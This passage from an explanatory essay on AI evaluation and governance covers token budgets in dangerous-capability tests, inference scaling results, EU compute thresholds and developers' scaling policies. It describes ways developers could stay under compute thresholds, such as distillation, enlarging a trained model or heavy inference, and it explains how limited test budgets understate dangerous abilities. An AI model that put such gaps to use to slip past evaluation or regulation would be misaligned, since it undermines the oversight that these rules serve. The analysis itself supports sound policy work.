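Acceleration could also come from sales. A cheaper model attracts buyers who couldn't justify the old price, and the developer can spend the revenue on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues give a separate condition for acceleration when compute grows as algorithms improve, but they have not yet estimated it. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the loop inside the laboratory, because new revenue has to pay for chips and data before it improves a model.

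## What should tests and rules assume about capabilities that are still too expensive?

People who test and regulate AI models have to decide how to treat abilities that cost too much to use today. A tester gives a model a budget, usually a number of tokens, and stops it when the budget runs out. If the model would have solved the task with five times as many tokens, the tester still records the same failure as for a model that could never solve it. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because a developer may release a model because it failed the test, and the cost of running it may then fall.

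### Scores at different budgets

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, looked for such mistakes in its own cybersecurity tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

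An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The average is equal to five minutes' pay for the $120-an-hour engineer. Users could afford the abilities that appeared late, but those abilities took more tokens than testers usually allowed.

Results in other subjects are more mixed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than published tests usually allow.

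| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (jobs on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
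| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests gained little partly because testers already allow many tokens for them. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where the usual limit is tiny and 600 times more tokens still made almost no difference. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

The two large gains are uncertain because the spread around each average is almost as big as the average, and McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems. They also counted an attempt as a success if any of the model's submissions was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they didn't. The higher figure applies better to a user who can tell when an answer works. A user who can't tell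 would gain less than either figure suggests, because she wouldn't know which submission to trust.

The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the longest cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If task length follows a power law between those two points, a tenfold speedup that bought 25 million tokens for the price of 2.5 million would extend it from 2 hours to about 9. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones did, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months to about three.

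AISI notes elsewhere that the 14-hour figure is rough, since the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. AISI has kept the 2.5-million limit for its main trend so that it can compare results over time. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI also says models succeed too often without the limit for it to calculate a horizon.

### How testers choose a limit

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest ones first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. On one AISI exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens.

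AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the token budget beyond which more tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues use a similar rule for overall scores, treating growth as weak if ten times more tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten that AISI tested were still improving on its short cybersecurity tasks at 50 million. Nobody has yet found a budget large enough to measure the models' full capabilities on those tests.

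A buyer would choose a limit differently. Irregular, which ran similar tests alongside AISI, proposes measuring the cost per success, meaning the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts at each limit produce one success at $1, 20 at $5 and 25 at $30. If every attempt uses its whole budget, a success costs $100 at the $1 limit, $25 at the $5 limit and $120 at the $30 limit. The buyer should choose the $5 limit, but a tester looking for dangerous abilities should care about the five extra successes at $30.

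Readers need to know the token, time and spending limits behind a score to interpret it. ARC Prize publishes costs beside its scores, but AISI says organisations don't yet report these limits consistently. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of score against compute, stating how many submissions a model gets and what feedback it receives, and comparing old and new models at the same budgets.

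### Laws that count training compute

Some laws avoid the problem of test budgets by looking at how much compute went into training. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Such a rule can be applied before there is a finished model to test, because a developer can estimate training compute before the run ends.

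A fixed compute threshold weakens over time because the same number of FLOP produces more capability every year. If better methods triple what each FLOP achieves annually, a developer two years from now will need only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that takes 10²⁵ today, and the new model will fall well below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold in response to more efficient algorithms or hardware.

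*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways a developer can deliberately stay below a compute threshold. The developer can train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, enlarge a trained model instead of starting from scratch, or use less compute for training and more for each answer.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed change to the EU rule |
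|---|---|---|
| Learning from an existing model | Up to about 10 times | Lower the line to 10²⁴ FLOP for such models, or cover any model whose teacher is above the line |
| Enlarging a trained model | 20% to 76% | Lower the line to 5 × 10²⁴, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious |
| 100 to 1,000 times more inference | About 100 times | Add the training compute that the extra inference replaces |
| 100,000 to a million times more inference, for mathematics and code | 1,000 to 10,000 times | Same, though regulators would struggle to monitor so many small models |

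The tenfold figure for learning from an existing model is generous. Some of the evidence for it is that the new models are about a tenth the size of their teachers, which doesn't show that they are equally capable. In the one direct comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos chart, the best such models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Still, a developer could train a powerful teacher and sell only a smaller model that falls below the threshold. Regulators would notice only if they checked for unreleased models.

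Fine-tuning shows how hard it is to write a rule around compute. The recitals to the AI Act include it in the total, although it is unclear whether every small adjustment counts. For a US executive order, since withdrawn, that set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They chose 15% because that much extra training produces a detectable improvement in predicting text. But this rule would have ignored the fine-tuning that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which took far less than 15%, even though matching its gain at following instructions would have taken thousands of times more training compute.

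Extra inference is the loophole most relevant to expensive capabilities. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. This is towards the optimistic end of the published estimates. Ord estimates that ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more training, so 10,000 times more inference would replace about 80 to 10,000 times more training, though gains often level off before that point.

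Someone who wants only a few answers can afford to pay far more for each one. If an ordinary answer costs a cent, one that uses 10,000 times as much inference costs $100. That is too much to pay for sorting the shop owner's email, but not for a single dangerous piece of information. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that developers may not bother to exploit the loophole because heavy inference is expensive to sell at scale. That is probably true of mass-market products, but it doesn't prevent misuse that requires only a few answers.

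Ord doesn't think regulators should abandon compute thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still use large amounts of training compute and can also benefit from heavy inference. He suggests that regulators could also cover models trained with as little as 10²⁴ FLOP if their developers have prepared them for heavy inference, or test capabilities directly with a large inference budget. The first change would complicate a simple rule. The EU AI Act already allows regulators to designate a model based on its capabilities, and the accompanying code of practice requires developers to take inference compute into account.

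### Triggers in a developer's own policy

Developers have also written rules that count efficiency gains directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary safety commitments, required a full assessment of dangerous capabilities when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model could meet that condition with at least a fourfold gain in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky subjects. Effective compute treats a more efficient method as if it were extra compute, so using three times more compute and methods three times as efficient counts as a ninefold increase. A developer making that increase over a year would reach the fourfold threshold in about seven and a half months. A tenfold training speedup that showed up fully in the tests would have met the condition without any added compute.

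The other trigger was six months of improvements in fine-tuning and in getting the best out of a model. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. In the comments on *anthropic rewrote its rsp*, a forum post criticising an earlier version of the policy, a member of an Anthropic safety team conceded that the company's tests had fallen significantly short of what the models could do, but argued that the models were so far from the danger thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have changed the result. That argument gets weaker as models approach the thresholds.

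In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer has the chapter on capability assessment, which had contained the fourfold trigger. The main sections of the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contain no numerical trigger for new tests. Anthropic commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The regular schedule is firmer than before, but outsiders will find it harder to check Anthropic's judgment of a model's capability than to check whether a numerical trigger has been met.

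The July version does include cost in its threshold for one capability, automated AI research. Part of the threshold is that Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost "within a factor of 5" of competitive. A model that could do the work for ten times what people cost wouldn't meet this condition. If the price of the work then fell 5 to 10 times a year, later models would meet it in four to five months even if they were no better at research. An unusually fast rise in AI capabilities is a separate way to cross the threshold, so Anthropic could still declare it crossed earlier.

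### Choosing how far ahead to test

Allowing a cost of five times the human one is a way to plan for falling prices, and a tester can do the same by giving a model several times the budget that users have today. A simpler policy is to test at today's budget and repeat the test as prices fall, which costs less and measures what people can do with the model now. This works if the developer retests on time and can still restrict the model, which is no longer possible once the model's parameters are published, because nobody can recall the copies.

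The right multiple of today's budget depends on how long the test result must remain valid. If the cost of using an ability falls by a factor of g each year and the result must hold for t years, the tester needs about gᵗ times today's budget, which is the waiting-time formula rearranged. For example, if a developer tests every six months and needs another three months to build safeguards, each result must hold for nine months. If costs fall tenfold a year, the test should allow about 5.6 times today's budget.

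| How long the result must hold | Cost falls 1.49-fold a year | Cost falls 5-fold a year | Cost falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months | 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Two years | 2.2 | 25 | 100 |

The faster rates apply to predicting how soon any AI system will offer the ability at an affordable price. They are too high for a single published model because they include gains from new models, which testers can examine separately. A published model gets cheaper to run mainly as chips improve, at a rate of 1.49-fold a year, and as programmers find faster ways to run it. To allow for two years of better chips and one tenfold speedup, a tester would use about 22 times today's budget.

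Testing with a larger budget is affordable for short tasks. AISI's set of 71 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, would cost about $3,550 per model at the $10 average. With 22 times the budget, it would cost up to about $78,000, and probably less, because an attempt ends when the model succeeds. With 100 times the budget, it would cost up to about $355,000, less than 1% of the estimated $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. Time is a bigger obstacle, since an attempt that takes a day could take three weeks with 22 times the budget. Splitting the budget among many short attempts is faster, but McFadyen and colleagues found that this helps least on tasks where the model works step by step in an environment that keeps the effects of earlier steps, such as a computer.

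A tester short on time can instead extrapolate from runs with smaller token budgets. In AISI's illustration, going from 50 million to 400 million tokens is three doublings and would raise the success rate from 30% to about 46%. AISI is working on forecasts of this kind, but some performance curves flatten, as HealthBench's did, so a developer shouldn't base a release decision on the forecast alone.

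Testing with a larger budget also raises more alarms about abilities that few people can use yet. Holding back a model because it can do something dangerous at 100 times today's budget may deny people its benefits for no immediate gain in safety. A reasonable compromise is to require safeguards before release if the dangerous ability appears at today's budget. If it appears only at the larger budget, the developer can prepare the safeguards and set a date for the next test. "Today's budget" should mean what a determined, well-funded misuser could spend, not what a typical customer spends.

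Extra inference in a test can simulate cheaper inference, but not the better model that a training speedup lets developers train for the same money. Developers therefore also need a rule like the fourfold trigger, so that a large gain in training efficiency leads to new tests even when the amount of compute hasn't changed.
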